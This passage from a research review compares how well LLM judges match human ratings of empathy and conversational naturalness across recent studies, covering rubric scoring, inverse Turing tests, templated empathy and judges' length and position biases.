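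To check GPT-4o's judgments, three graduate-level annotators scored 70 of the dialogues with the same rubric. The Spearman correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the average human score was as follows.

| Quality | Correlation with people | ICC among the three annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Respectful tone | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Specificity and engagement | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Ethical guidance | 0.34 | 0.69 |

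GPT-4o did best on empathy, the quality that Meng and colleagues' judges handled worst. The figures in the ICC column are for the average of three annotators, so individual ratings were less reliable than those figures. A standard conversion puts the reliability of one annotator's empathy ratings at about 0.46. GPT-4o therefore followed the group's average quite well on a quality that individual people found hard to rate consistently.

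The mix of chatbots probably raised GPT-4o's correlation. The 70 dialogues came from five chatbots. For Empathy, GPT-4o gave Cosmo-3B, a small model trained on prosocial dialogue, an average of 4.2, and gave the other four averages between 6.5 and 7.4. A judge could get a good part of its correlation just by noticing which dialogues came from a weak chatbot.

Judges can agree on chatbots' overall ranking but differ on finer comparisons, such as whether extra training made a chatbot more empathetic. Deng and colleagues report that Emotional-LLaMA, a version of Llama 3 trained further on empathetic conversations, shows more empathy than the original. GPT-4o's scores support this, at 6.81 for the trained version and 6.47 for the original. When the researchers had Gemini 2.5 score the same dialogues, it ranked the five chatbots in the same order as GPT-4o on the overall average but gave these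 two nearly equal empathy scores, 6.14 and 6.12. When Gemini scored whole dialogues instead of single replies, the original came out slightly ahead.

*EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge's ratings with people's separately for each model, which avoids the problem of mixing strong and weak chatbots. In its two-turn Japanese dialogues, someone with a chronic illness describes a situation and a supporter answers. Four models each generated 100 dialogues. Two were small Japanese models that the researchers had trained further on examples written by crowdworkers. The others were a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and OpenAI's o3-pro, by far the strongest of the four. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge, and three crowdworkers rated each dialogue. These are the results for General Empathy, on a scale from 1 to 5.

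| Model that wrote the dialogues | Judge's average | People's average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 5.00 | 4.03 | None |
| DeepSeek model | 4.25 | 4.04 | 0.72 |
| LLM-jp, trained further | 2.47 | 3.27 | 0.61 |
| Swallow, trained further | 2.30 | 3.16 | 0.46 |

For the three weaker models, the judge's scores correlated reasonably well with people's scores across dialogues. For o3-pro, the correlation was undefined because the judge gave all 100 dialogues a 5. On a related measure, how well the supporter picked up the patient's exact emotion, the judge's average for o3-pro was 4.99 and the correlation was only 0.16.

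The judge scored the two small models about 0.8 points lower than people did and o3-pro almost a point higher, so its scores exaggerated the differences between models. People rated o3-pro and the DeepSeek model practically equal on General Empathy, whereas the judge put o3-pro 0.75 points ahead.

She and colleagues read the dialogues on which people and the judge differed most. In these, o3-pro's replies were polite, accurate and constructive. They might point out what the patient had done wrong and add that there was still time to correct it. Human raters wanted the supporter to acknowledge the patient's frustration first, and felt that the advice could put more pressure on someone already struggling. The researchers also had Gemini explain its scores, and it cited correct information, proper politeness and suitable advice. An explanation written afterwards may not describe how the model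 arrived at the score, but this one fits the pattern.

The researchers suspect that Gemini 2.5 Flash could not judge o3-pro properly because o3-pro is the more capable model, and they advise choosing judges that can outperform the models under test. This may well help, but Meng and colleagues' results suggest it isn't enough. Their second judge, GLM-5, was far larger than the open models that wrote most of the counselling sessions, yet its empathy scores barely correlated with people's.

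### Who wrote the support

The studies differ in several ways. The differences that seem most likely to matter are who wrote the support, how precise the question was, and whether raters scored one reply or a whole conversation.

| Study | Who wrote the support | What raters scored | Agreement on empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Models | Whole counselling sessions | Correlations of 0.01 and 0.03 |
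| Badawi and colleagues | Nine models, plus the original reply | Single replies | Consistency of 0.84 to 0.91, on averages |
| Mendonça and colleagues | Models | Whole dialogues | F1 below 0.4 for a lack of empathy |
| Kumar and colleagues | People | Short exchanges and longer chats | Kappa of 0.17 to 0.86, depending on the question |
| Deng and colleagues | Models | Whole dialogues | Correlation of 0.65 |
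| She and colleagues | Models | Two-turn dialogues | Correlations of 0.46 to 0.72, and none for o3-pro |

Kumar and colleagues are the only ones whose judges rated support written entirely by people, and their results are among the best. This fits JUDGE-BENCH, in which Bavaresco and colleagues found that all the models agreed with human raters better on human-written text than on machine-generated text. GPT-4o's ratings of how plausible a reply was in a telephone conversation between two people had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings. On Persona Chat and Topical Chat, where older dialogue systems wrote most of the replies, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.26.

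Human raters are also less consistent on those two datasets, but by much less. Bavaresco and colleagues compared individual raters with the group to estimate the highest correlation a judge could be expected to reach, which was 0.80 for the telephone conversations, 0.61 for Persona Chat and 0.56 for Topical Chat.

They suspect that LLMs are biased towards text like their own. Their evidence can't rule out other explanations, because the human-written and machine-generated datasets also involve different tasks and questions. They also don't include empathy among the eight qualities they compare across datasets. Badawi and colleagues' material would allow a more direct test, because it includes an original reply and nine model replies to every message. If the judges overrated the empathy of the models' replies much more than that of the original replies, authorship would be a likely cause.

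But authorship can't fully explain the results. Models wrote the support in Deng and colleagues' study and in She and colleagues', and the judges there did well as long as some replies were visibly poor. A simpler explanation may be that judges struggle when every reply is fluent, polite and supportive on the surface. Strong language models nearly always write that way, but people don't. For instance, strong warmth was rare in the support-forum replies that Sharma and colleagues labelled. Human-written support therefore varies in ways that are easy to see, while the replies of a model such as o3-pro may differ mainly in whether the warmth suits the person.

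### How precise the question is

Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that researchers could improve agreement by replacing one broad question with several narrow ones. Gemini's kappa was higher on each of the three parts of the EPITOME questionnaire (0.59 to 0.76) than on the single Empathy question (0.35).

Badawi and colleagues' rubric also gives the idea some support. A 5 for Guidance requires specific, actionable steps, which a judge can look for in the text. The difference between a 4 and a 5 for Empathy is whether the warmth "could be deeper", and nothing in the text shows how deep is deep enough. This could be why the judges' scores were further above the experts' on Empathy than on Guidance, even though the judges ranked the models about equally well on both.

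Still, wording can't be the only cause. The Interpretations and Empathy questions are both essentially about whether the reply shows an understanding of the person's feelings. But experts agreed with each other much less on Interpretations than on Empathy. Gemini's agreement with the experts was much higher on Interpretations. The two questions were used with different conversations and scales (three points for Interpretations, five for Empathy), and those differences evidently affected agreement.

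The study by She et al. comes closer to a fair test because its raters answered both a general and a more specific empathy question about the same dialogues. General Empathy covers how warmly the supporter acknowledges and validates the patient's feelings. Emotion-Specific Empathy covers whether the supporter identifies the patient's exact emotion and responds to it. The more specific question did not consistently change how well the judge's scores correlated with human ratings. For the DeepSeek model, the correlation was 0.72 on the general question and 0.74 on the specific one. It fell from 0.61 to 0.51 for LLM-jp and rose from 0.46 to 0.51 for Swallow.

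But that question is specific about emotions, and a judge still has to infer the emotion and decide whether the reply suits it. Encouraging Elaboration and Explorations, the questions on which Gemini did best, ask about something the supporter does. Having a behaviour to look for may help a judge more than having a narrow definition. Splitting the questions too finely can also make them redundant. Kumar and colleagues found that the experts' answers to eight of the nine questions in the Perceived Empathy questionnaire overlapped heavily.

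### One reply or a whole conversation

Meng et al. and Mendonça et al. had judges read whole conversations, and both found that the judges did poorly on empathy. The length of the conversations may be the cause, since a judge has to weigh many replies at once and may lose track of how they relate.

In Kumar and colleagues' data, agreement with experts doesn't simply fall as conversations get longer. Gemini's average kappa with the experts was 0.60 on the longest conversations, which typically had 13 turns and 385 words. It was 0.66 on the Reddit exchanges rated with EPITOME, which consist of one post and one reply. The lowest average, 0.28, was on Empathetic Dialogues, whose conversations had only 5 turns and 75 words.

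Faults that only show up across turns may matter more. Over 13 turns, a chatbot may give the same reply three times, which people rarely do. Deng and colleagues describe "refusal looping", in which a user keeps arguing and the chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word. They also found that breakdowns became more likely as the user's emotions escalated.

GPT-4o's scores barely reflect this. It scored each reply separately, with the conversation so far as context, and also scored each dialogue as a whole. If repeating a reply makes it worse, dialogues with such loops should score lower as a whole than their replies do on average. But for each of the five chatbots, the average Empathy scores for replies and for whole dialogues differed by no more than 0.05 points on the ten-point scale. For GPT-4o's own dialogues, they were 7.41 and 7.43, respectively.

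## Can a judge tell natural conversation from unnatural?

In 2023, GPT-4's naturalness scores for single chatbot replies agreed moderately well with people's, but the scores from newer judges in Meng and colleagues' study of counselling sessions barely did, so using a newer judge doesn't guarantee agreement. Results since 2024 depend a good deal on who wrote the conversation, what the judge could compare it with, and exactly what the researchers asked.

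### Group chats with three characters

The most discouraging results come from casual group conversation. In *Simple Agents, Biased Judges*, Samanta, Shohan and colleagues (2026) had six models write chats between three invented characters, such as a 68-year-old retired librarian who collects stamps. Each chat ran for 12 turns on one of ten topics, from plant-based diets to planning a hypothetical heist. The models had instructions to chat casually, use fillers and slang, and keep each turn to 20 words.

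Eight graduate students read the chats in pairs without knowing which models had written them. For each pair, they chose the more natural chat, the more engaging one, and the group they would rather go on chatting with. They could also call a tie. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answered the same questions as judges. As a precaution, the researchers showed each judge every pair in both orders and asked for its reasons before its verdict. They also instructed it not to favour longer turns and to consider a tie when the chats were close.

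The agreement figures are for the last question, overall preference.

| Who is compared | Kappa | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| People with each other | 0.29 | 21% |
| People with Gemini 3 Flash | 0.18 | 0% (judge) |
| People with GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0% (judge) |
| People with Llama 3.3 | 0.11 | 0.2% (judge) |
| Judges with each other | 0.68 | |

Six models and ten topics make 150 pairs of chats. The paper bases these figures on 319 comparisons, so it probably counts some pairs more than once because several people rated them.

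People didn't agree with each other very much, so no judge could have matched them closely. The language-model judges agreed with each other far more, which suggests that they share a standard that people don't.

Ties explain some of the gap, because a judge that never calls a tie will miss the 21% of comparisons in which people did. GPT-5.2's verdict matched the human one 47.3% of the time, compared with about 40% for a judge picking one of the two chats at random. Samanta and colleagues treat 47.3% as no better than a coin toss, but a tie was also a possible answer. Where people did have a preference, GPT-5.2 picked the same chat about 60% of the time, which is only slightly better than guessing.

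The judges also disagreed with people about which models wrote the best chats. These are the shares of comparisons that each model won.

| Model that wrote the chats | People | Llama 3.3 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 86% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 40% | 84% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 46% | 52% | 12% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 66% | 58% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36% | 38% | 36% | 28% |
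| Qwen 3 30B | 18% | 18% | 14% | 20% |

People rated some comparisons as ties, which count as a win for neither chat, so the average model won 39% of its comparisons with human raters and 50% with the judges. Even allowing for ties, people put four models within two points of each other, while every judge put GPT-5.1 clearly first. GPT-5.2 preferred GPT-5.1's chats in all 50 comparisons. OpenAI made both models, but favouritism alone doesn't seem to explain the judges' rankings. The Gemini judge also ranked GPT-5.1 above Google's own Gemini 3 Pro, and Llama 3.3 ranked its own chats second to last, as people did.

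Judges and people did agree about Qwen, which everyone ranked last or next to last. The studies of empathy also found that judges could usually recognize a clearly weaker writer.

Length predicts the judges' ranking quite well. GPT-5.1's turns averaged 31 tokens (words or pieces of words), Qwen's 18, and the other models' between 21 and 24. Across the six models, average length accounted for 51% to 94% of the variation in win rates, depending on the judge. For people's win rates the figure was 40%, but it drops to about 8% without Qwen, whose chats were short and unpopular. The judges' figures stay between 36% and 92% without Qwen. With so few models, the judges could be responding to some other feature of GPT-5.1's writing rather than its length.

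Samanta and colleagues report similar win rates for naturalness but no kappa. A judge can also find one chat more natural and prefer the other overall. In one sample pair, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 found Gemma's chat more natural but preferred GPT-5.1's overall. The human rater called naturalness a tie.

### Swapping a speaker and shuffling the turns

The judges might have preferred GPT-5.1's chats because they were better as whole conversations, or because of how GPT-5.1 writes individual lines. To find out, the researchers replaced one speaker in a group of three Llama speakers with GPT-5.1, keeping the topics and characters the same. A group with mixed voices should be less consistent, so rewarding consistency would not lead a judge to prefer it.

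Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 both preferred the mixed group to the all-Llama group, and an all-GPT-5.1 group to the mixed group, on all ten topics. The more lines GPT-5.1 wrote, the better the judges liked the chat. People were nearly evenly split. The mixed group won 38% of their votes and lost 33% against the all-Llama group, and won 38% and lost 38% against the all-GPT-5.1 group. The rest were ties.

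Ten wins out of ten would happen by chance only once in 1,024 tries, so the judges' preference is real, at least for these topics. The human result is less certain. The percentages fit totals of 24 and 21 votes, so few that the test could easily have missed a mild human preference for GPT-5.1's lines. The test shows that one speaker can change a judge's verdict on a whole chat, but it can't show which feature of that speaker's lines was responsible, because GPT-5.1 differs from Llama in style as well as length.

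The researchers also shuffled the turns in GPT-5.1's chats, so that an answer might come before its question, and compared these chats with Qwen's unshuffled ones. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 preferred the shuffled chat on all ten topics.

Samanta and colleagues conclude from this that judges don't reliably penalize a broken conversation, but their choice of opponent weakens the result. People liked Qwen least of all the models, and these two judges almost always ranked it near the bottom, so a judge could have marked the shuffled chats down heavily and still preferred them to Qwen's. Comparing each shuffled chat with its own original would have shown whether the judges noticed the damage. The researchers also report no human votes on the shuffled chats, so it is unclear how many people would have preferred Qwen's.

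Some evidence suggests that judges notice severe incoherence. *Style over Substance*, a companion paper by Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, reports that judges can detect extreme topic drift but still prefer lines that sound like an AI assistant.

The researchers found no suitable collection of spontaneous human group chat, so the students in these tests always chose between two artificial chats. A judge that is poor at this task might still do well when one of the chats is real.

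### A negotiation with a human script

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) compared generated dialogue with human writing. A company that makes communication training software provided an exercise in which a customer haggles with a software supplier over a contract. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on 90 of the company's scenarios, then had it write an alternative to each of 23 of the supplier's scripted turns.

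Thirty-eight people each went through about half of the dialogue. At every turn they chose the reply that fitted better, and afterwards they rated all the replies on six qualities, including naturalness, scored from 1 to 3.

The model's replies started out about as natural as the script, then fell behind. In the fitted trends, the script's naturalness rose by about 0.35 points over the dialogue, while the model's fell by about 0.1. Most of the gap therefore came from the script's improvement, although Lu and colleagues describe a sharp decline in the model's performance.

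Some of the model's problems are obvious in the transcript. Its supplier promises "I'll see what I can do" in two consecutive turns and again a few turns later. When the customer asks for compensation, the supplier answers, "You have to see it my way, too. We can't give discounts." Only 5% of participants preferred that to the script, in which the supplier offers a free consultant for two weeks.

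The researchers then had four LLM judges rate the same replies. Gemini 2.0 Flash's ratings of overall quality came closest to the human ratings, so the researchers tested it again with example turns from the dialogue added to its prompt. The table gives its Pearson correlations with the human ratings.

| Examples in the prompt | Naturalness, all replies | Naturalness, script only | Naturalness, model's replies only | Overall quality, all replies |
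|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| First three turns | 0.32 | 0.40 | -0.08 | 0.56 |
| Three random turns | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| First six turns | 0.30 | 0.36 | -0.13 | 0.63 |
| Six random turns | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

Lu and colleagues report strong alignment between Gemini and people, but this holds only for overall quality. Gemini's naturalness ratings were moderately good with examples and poor without them. For the model's own replies, they were close to useless under every prompt. With only 23 replies of each kind, the individual figures are rough. The examples also came from the dialogue Gemini was rating, so they might help less with a new one.

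Gemini did better when it chose between the two replies. It chose 50 times at each turn, with the replies in random order. The share of times it chose the model's reply correlated at 0.66 with the share of people who did. The researchers then used Gemini on three more scenarios that people hadn't rated. It consistently preferred the human script, and its ratings again suggested that the gap widened over time, though this narrowly missed statistical significance.

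So Gemini agreed with people that the human script was better, and roughly on where it was better. But it couldn't tell which of the model's replies sounded more natural, which a developer would need to know to improve the model.

### Single replies next to a human original

Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, found that LLM judges were statistically indistinguishable from human raters. They re-examined LAPDOG, a system that looks up short stories to flesh out a chatbot's invented character. For each of 20 casual dialogues, they collected three possible next replies: one from LAPDOG, one from a simpler system without the stories, and the one the person in the original dialogue had written. Two people, one of them an author of the paper, and two models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, rated each reply from 1 to 5 for overall quality.

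The two people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.44. Correlations between a person and a judge averaged 0.43 and ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. The researchers calculated the correlations separately for each source of replies, so a judge could not raise its correlation just by rating the human replies, which were generally the best, above the others.

Zhang and Traum call these correlations very high, which somewhat overstates them. With 20 dialogues, a significance test could have detected only a large difference between judges and people. Still, the judges agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other.

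The machine replies in this study were often clumsy, which made the task easier. In one dialogue, a character who has just introduced himself as an electrician in Texas says he is a recluse who builds robots. Modern models seldom make mistakes like that. The raters also gave a single score for overall quality, so the study is only indirect evidence about naturalness.

A judge can't always tell whether a turn is natural, even with a human-written turn to compare it with. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional writers to compose dialogues about everyday tasks, such as fixing a printer. Models then wrote alternatives to the writers' turns, and five annotators rated how closely each alternative matched the original in content and in style. In one sample, a customer wants help choosing a car. The writer's assistant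 suggests test-driving one popular truck, while the model's assistant asks six questions in a numbered list.

For style, the LLM judges' scores correlated with people's at only 0.15 to 0.35, depending on the prompt, while a simple automatic measure of similarity between the two texts reached 0.41. The judges did better when the annotators agreed with each other. On a five-point scale, they matched the most common human score 34% of the time when only two of the five annotators had chosen it, and 63% of the time when all five had. Judging whether a text matches a particular writer's style is a narrower task than judging whether it sounds natural, but a judge that evaluates conversation well should be able to do both.

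### Telling people from machines

People can disagree about whether a conversation sounds natural, but the question of who wrote it has a right answer. In a Turing test, a human interrogator chats with a hidden "witness" and decides whether it is a person or a machine. Researchers have reversed the test by having a language model read the transcripts and decide. This is an imperfect test of a judge's sense of naturalness, since real people can sound stilted, but it avoids relying on human raters.

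Early results were poor. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave 500 transcripts to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a group of students. GPT-3.5 was right 31.4% of the time, GPT-4 36.4% and the students 48.6%, all below the 50% expected from guessing. The original interrogators, who could ask their own questions, had been right 64.8% of the time.

GPT-4 identified the best GPT-4-based witness as human more often than it did real people, 71% of the time compared with 35%. It correctly identified ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as an AI in every transcript. As with the group chats, the judges agreed with each other more than with people. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict on 69% of transcripts but agreed with the original interrogators on only 44%. The judges and people all cited unnatural responses most often when explaining why they thought a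 witness was an AI, but they found different responses unnatural.

The strongest models of 2026 are much better at this. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) used 557 pairs of conversations, each with one human witness and one AI witness, and asked the judge which witness was human. The transcripts came from Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Interrogators in that experiment chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a nerdy, laid-back 19-year-old who never ends a sentence with a period and usually answers in fewer than five words.

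| Who decided | All pairs | AI without a character | AI playing a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Human interrogators, live | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |

Both judges beat the interrogators by a wide margin and were almost perfect when the AI wrote in its usual style. They lost most of that advantage when the AI played a brief, casual character. Weaker judges did no better than the 2024 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 45% and 47%, compared with 48.3% for the old GPT-4, so the improvement is limited to the strongest models.

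The comparison with people isn't entirely fair. The interrogators had five minutes to question two witnesses at once, while the judges read finished transcripts. The judges were also newer than the AI witnesses and may have learned during training what those models sound like, as Hager and colleagues acknowledge.

The way researchers ask the question also matters. *HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026) used the same 557 pairs. When asked directly which witness was human, GPT-5 was right 64.8% of the time. The researchers then had it rate each conversation on 32 traits, such as whether the witness uses humour or makes typos, and trained a simple classifier to turn the ratings into a verdict. Accuracy rose to 77.5%. For GPT-OSS 120B, it rose from 40.4% to 73.9%. The ratings evidently contained useful information about the differences between people and machines, which the models used poorly when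 giving a direct verdict.

In a shortened version of the classifier with 16 traits, the strongest sign that a witness was human was keeping replies brief and casual. A higher GPT-5 rating for "natural, idiomatic phrasing" counted as evidence that the witness was an AI, the opposite of what most people would expect. The traits overlap, so the weight on any one of them is hard to interpret, and Hasan and colleagues caution that the weights aren't a universal measure of human-likeness.

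Judges have done worse in group conversation. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put people and models together in anonymous four-way chats lasting three minutes, then asked everyone which participants were human. People's accuracy was 72.1% and the models' was 46.9%. The paper gives two incompatible descriptions of what counted as a correct answer, so the gap is more informative than the exact figures. The models too often mistook other models for people. They were small, with at most about 20 billion parameters, and only 17 people took part.

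Speech has been difficult too. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine models listened to recorded conversations and scored 45.3% on average. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 62.8%, and people scored 72.8%. GPT-4o's audio model labelled nearly everything human, including all but one of the 144 conversations with synthesized voices.

People's accuracy varies a lot between experiments. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Finnish Turing test, interrogators' final verdicts were right in 47% of 36 games, wrong in 44% and undecided in the rest. When people can't tell human conversation from machine conversation, a language-model judge that can't either is hardly misjudging naturalness.

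### What separates the good results from the bad

The studies differ in how many people were talking, whether the material included human writing, and whether the conversation was casual or task-based.

| Study | Speakers | Kind of talk | Human writing included | How the judges did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samanta and colleagues | Three | Casual | No | Much worse than people |
| Di Maio and colleagues | Four | Casual | Yes | Much worse than people |
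| Lu and colleagues | Two | Negotiation | Yes | Well on overall quality, poorly on the naturalness of model-written replies |
| Subasic and colleagues | Two | Everyday tasks | Yes | Poorly on style |
| Zhang and Traum | Two | Casual | Yes | About as well as people |
| Hager and colleagues | Two | Casual questioning | Yes | Better than people, for the strongest judges |

Judges had both their best and worst results on casual talk, so casualness alone doesn't explain their errors. They seem to do worse with more than two speakers, but only two of the studies included such conversations. One of those used small models as judges, and the other included no human conversation. Group conversations may well be harder to judge, because natural group talk is full of interruptions and short reactions that look like flaws when read one at a time. Testing this would require the same strong judge to rate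 two-person and group conversations from the same source.

There is better evidence that it matters whether a human wrote the text. In the negotiation study, the same judge with the same prompt agreed moderately well with people's naturalness ratings on the script and hardly at all on the model's replies. This fits Bavaresco and colleagues' finding that judges agree with people more on human-written text. Human text also gives the judge an easy contrast with machine text, at least until the machine imitates people well. The drop from 95.8% to 59.0% when the AI played a character shows how easily that contrast can disappear.

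The wording of the question may affect a judge's answer as much as the conversations themselves. When researchers asked GPT-5.5 which witness was human, it nearly always recognized the usual style of an AI model as a machine's. When they asked GPT-5.2 which group chat sounded more like real people, it usually favoured GPT-5.1's long turns. These were different judges reading different conversations, so the contrast is only suggestive. Asking one judge both questions about the same chats would test this directly. If the judge recognized a chat as machine-written and still rated it more natural, the problem would be its idea of "natural", and improving its ability to detect machine-written text wouldn't help.

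## Why would a judge reward the signs of warmth and fluency?

Judges tend to be too generous to text written by strong language models. GPT-5-Nano gave top marks for empathy to the therapist who kept praising the same plan, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave every one of o3-pro's 100 dialogues a 5. People who read the same text were less impressed. There are five main explanations, and each predicts something different.

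| Explanation | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| The judge credits warm phrases without checking that they fit | A repeated or misplaced phrase scores as well as an apt one |
| Training on human preferences makes the judge favour long, polished text like its own | Longer text, and the judge's own text, win more often than they deserve |
| One overall impression fills every scale | Scores for different qualities move together, and less so when the judge rates each one separately |
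| The judge avoids low scores for polite text | Polite text rarely scores low, even when it is poor |
| Transcripts lack tone, timing and shared history | Judges do worst on transcripts that have lost the most |

### Phrases that match the rubric

Rubrics for empathy list criteria such as acknowledging feelings, validating them or showing understanding. The easiest way to apply such a rubric is to look for sentences that do those things. A judge that works this way will give "That sounds really hard" as much credit the tenth time as the first.

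It will also fail to notice when warmth is about the wrong thing. She and her colleagues had reviewers look for such replies when they built their Japanese dataset. In one example, an angry patient complains that a doctor doesn't care, and the supporter answers, "I can only imagine how sad and lonely you must feel." The reply would score high on most questionnaires because it names two feelings and expresses concern, but it doesn't address the patient's anger.

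The clearest evidence that repetition matters comes from people who took part in the conversations. Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *MATE*, had 82 young adults in Korea chat with GPT-4o. Each participant answered 33 questions that grew more personal over three stages of about 15 minutes, and GPT-4o answered them too, in the voice of an invented character. In the first of two studies, participants often described the replies as generic agreement. One complained that GPT-4o was "just picking keywords", and noticed that nearly every reply ended with "Shall we move on to the next question?" Each reply contained some acknowledgement or validation, but the validation was the same whatever the person had shared.

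The researchers then tested whether scoring each reply separately would detect the problem. From interviews after the second study, they identified 20 participants who found the empathy hollow, too positive or unconditional, and 9 who found that it suited what they said. They scored these participants' conversations, in English translation, with the automatic empathy measure that Sharma and colleagues developed alongside EPITOME. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly on any dimension. With so few people, the test could have detected only a large difference, and the measure is a small trained model, not an LLM judge reading the whole transcript. The result still supports the narrower point that counting empathic language reply by reply can miss what the recipient objects to.

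A large LLM judge may make the same mistake with a whole transcript, but this is still a conjecture. Researchers could easily test it directly by taking a good session, replacing several of the therapist's replies with copies of an earlier one, and measuring how far the empathy score falls.

There is some evidence that judges respond to more than surface features. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) asked people which of two conversations was more empathic. The larger the gap between an LLM's scores for the two, the more often people chose the one with the higher score. Each extra point of difference raised the odds by 15%, which would turn an even chance into about 53%. The relationship is weak but statistically solid, so the scores do track something that people respond to. That could still be surface warmth, though, because people also like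 warm phrases.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and LLM ratings of 300 samples of model behaviour. The intraclass correlation was 0.51 for guardedness and 0.45 for verbosity, but only 0.12 for deference. This fits the idea that judges rate what they can find in the words, since verbosity is visible in the text while deference depends on how a reply relates to what the other person wanted. But some qualities may be hard for people to rate too. In *Play Favorites* (2025), LLM judges agreed best with people on completeness and helpfulness, where people also agreed more with one another.

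### Templated empathy

Language models repeat themselves when they offer support. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) breaks supportive replies into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing what the person said, validating the feeling, giving advice and disclosing a similar experience. It then examines the order in which writers used them.

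Most model replies followed one template. It may open with an expression of emotion such as "I'm so sorry to hear that". It then restates the problem, tells the person that the feeling is normal, and gives advice and information, followed by more reassurance and more advice. The table gives the share of replies that fit the template.

| Study | Human writers | Models | Human replies that fit | Model replies that fit |
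|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 Reddit posts | People with a psychology background | GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 | 40% | 83% to 90% |
| 1,000 Reddit posts | Authors of the top-rated comments | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen3 | 6% | 60% to 83% |

The comparison is slightly tilted toward finding the template in model replies, because the researchers built it around patterns they had noticed there. A template designed to fit human replies might reveal more regularity in human writing than these figures suggest. Still, when the second study used new posts and newer models, the template carried over to the models' replies much better than to people's.

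Models and people also used different tactics. No model in the first study shared a personal experience, while 17% of the human replies did, and on Reddit 68% did. The models almost never asked questions, although EPITOME treats exploring the person's experience as one of the three parts of expressed empathy.

Yet people liked the model replies more. In the first study, separate raters gave them average empathy scores of 4.14 to 4.20, versus 3.71 for the human replies. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite one review in which all 19 comparisons favoured AI-written support, and another in which 13 of 15 studies did. So a judge that gives a high score to a single templated reply agrees with most people.

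The disagreement probably arises over many replies. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect readers to notice the pattern after several interactions, but they didn't test this. Hong and colleagues' participants did notice it, within about 45 minutes. Still, even participants who found GPT-4o's replies mechanical reported feeling closer to it after each stage.

In the second study, Hong and colleagues tried to fix the problem by having GPT-4o criticize and rewrite each reply before sending it. They told it to use everyday language and to show empathy only where the person's concern suited the character it was playing. The formal phrasing almost disappeared, and some participants were surprised by how human the chat felt. But expressions of agreement became 72% more frequent. When the character's personality resembled the participant's, 10 of 16 people found the chatbot overly positive, compared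 with 1 of 13 in the first study. One participant compared it to Joy, the relentlessly cheerful character in the film *Inside Out*.

After the first stage, people in the second study felt closer to the chatbot than people in the first study (an average of 2.87 against 2.26 on a seven-point scale), but by the third stage the difference was no longer significant. An evaluator who read only the opening of each conversation would have concluded that the rewriting worked.

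### Length and polish

Developers usually train chat models partly on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to write the kind they choose. If people tend to choose longer, more polished answers, the model will learn to write them and may also rate them higher when it acts as a judge.

People do tend to judge by surface signs. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators took an answer's density and number of references as evidence of quality, whether or not the references were credible.

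The measurements for LLM judges are less consistent. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarize 200 news articles and four judges compare the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, and winners averaged 13 to 14 words more than losers. The longer summaries might have been better, so the researchers had the models rewrite until each summary was close to a tenth of its article's length. The longer one then won only 57% of the time, which suggests that length had driven much of the original result. The study collected no human ratings, so it doesn't show whether people would have preferred the longer summaries too.

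Once length was no longer a factor, the judges became sensitive to position and tended to favour the summary next to the article in the prompt. For one judge, swapping the order reversed 53% of the verdicts. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they find little difference in quality. Similarly, if every reply in a generated dialogue is fluent and kind, a judge may decide on a feature that has little to do with the question.

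Other studies found little length bias, or a preference for shorter answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three judges, one of them a Llama model, preferred expanded answers, while GPT-4o was neutral and Claude leaned towards shorter ones. When the longer answer was more complete, all the judges usually chose it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, but warned against generalizing from a single set of instructions.

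The newest judges seem to penalize padding. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and three other 2026 models. Earlier tests had padded the worse of two answers, which catches only judges that reward padding. They also padded the better answer, which catches judges that penalize it, and all five models showed a bias in that test. The models had almost no position bias left.

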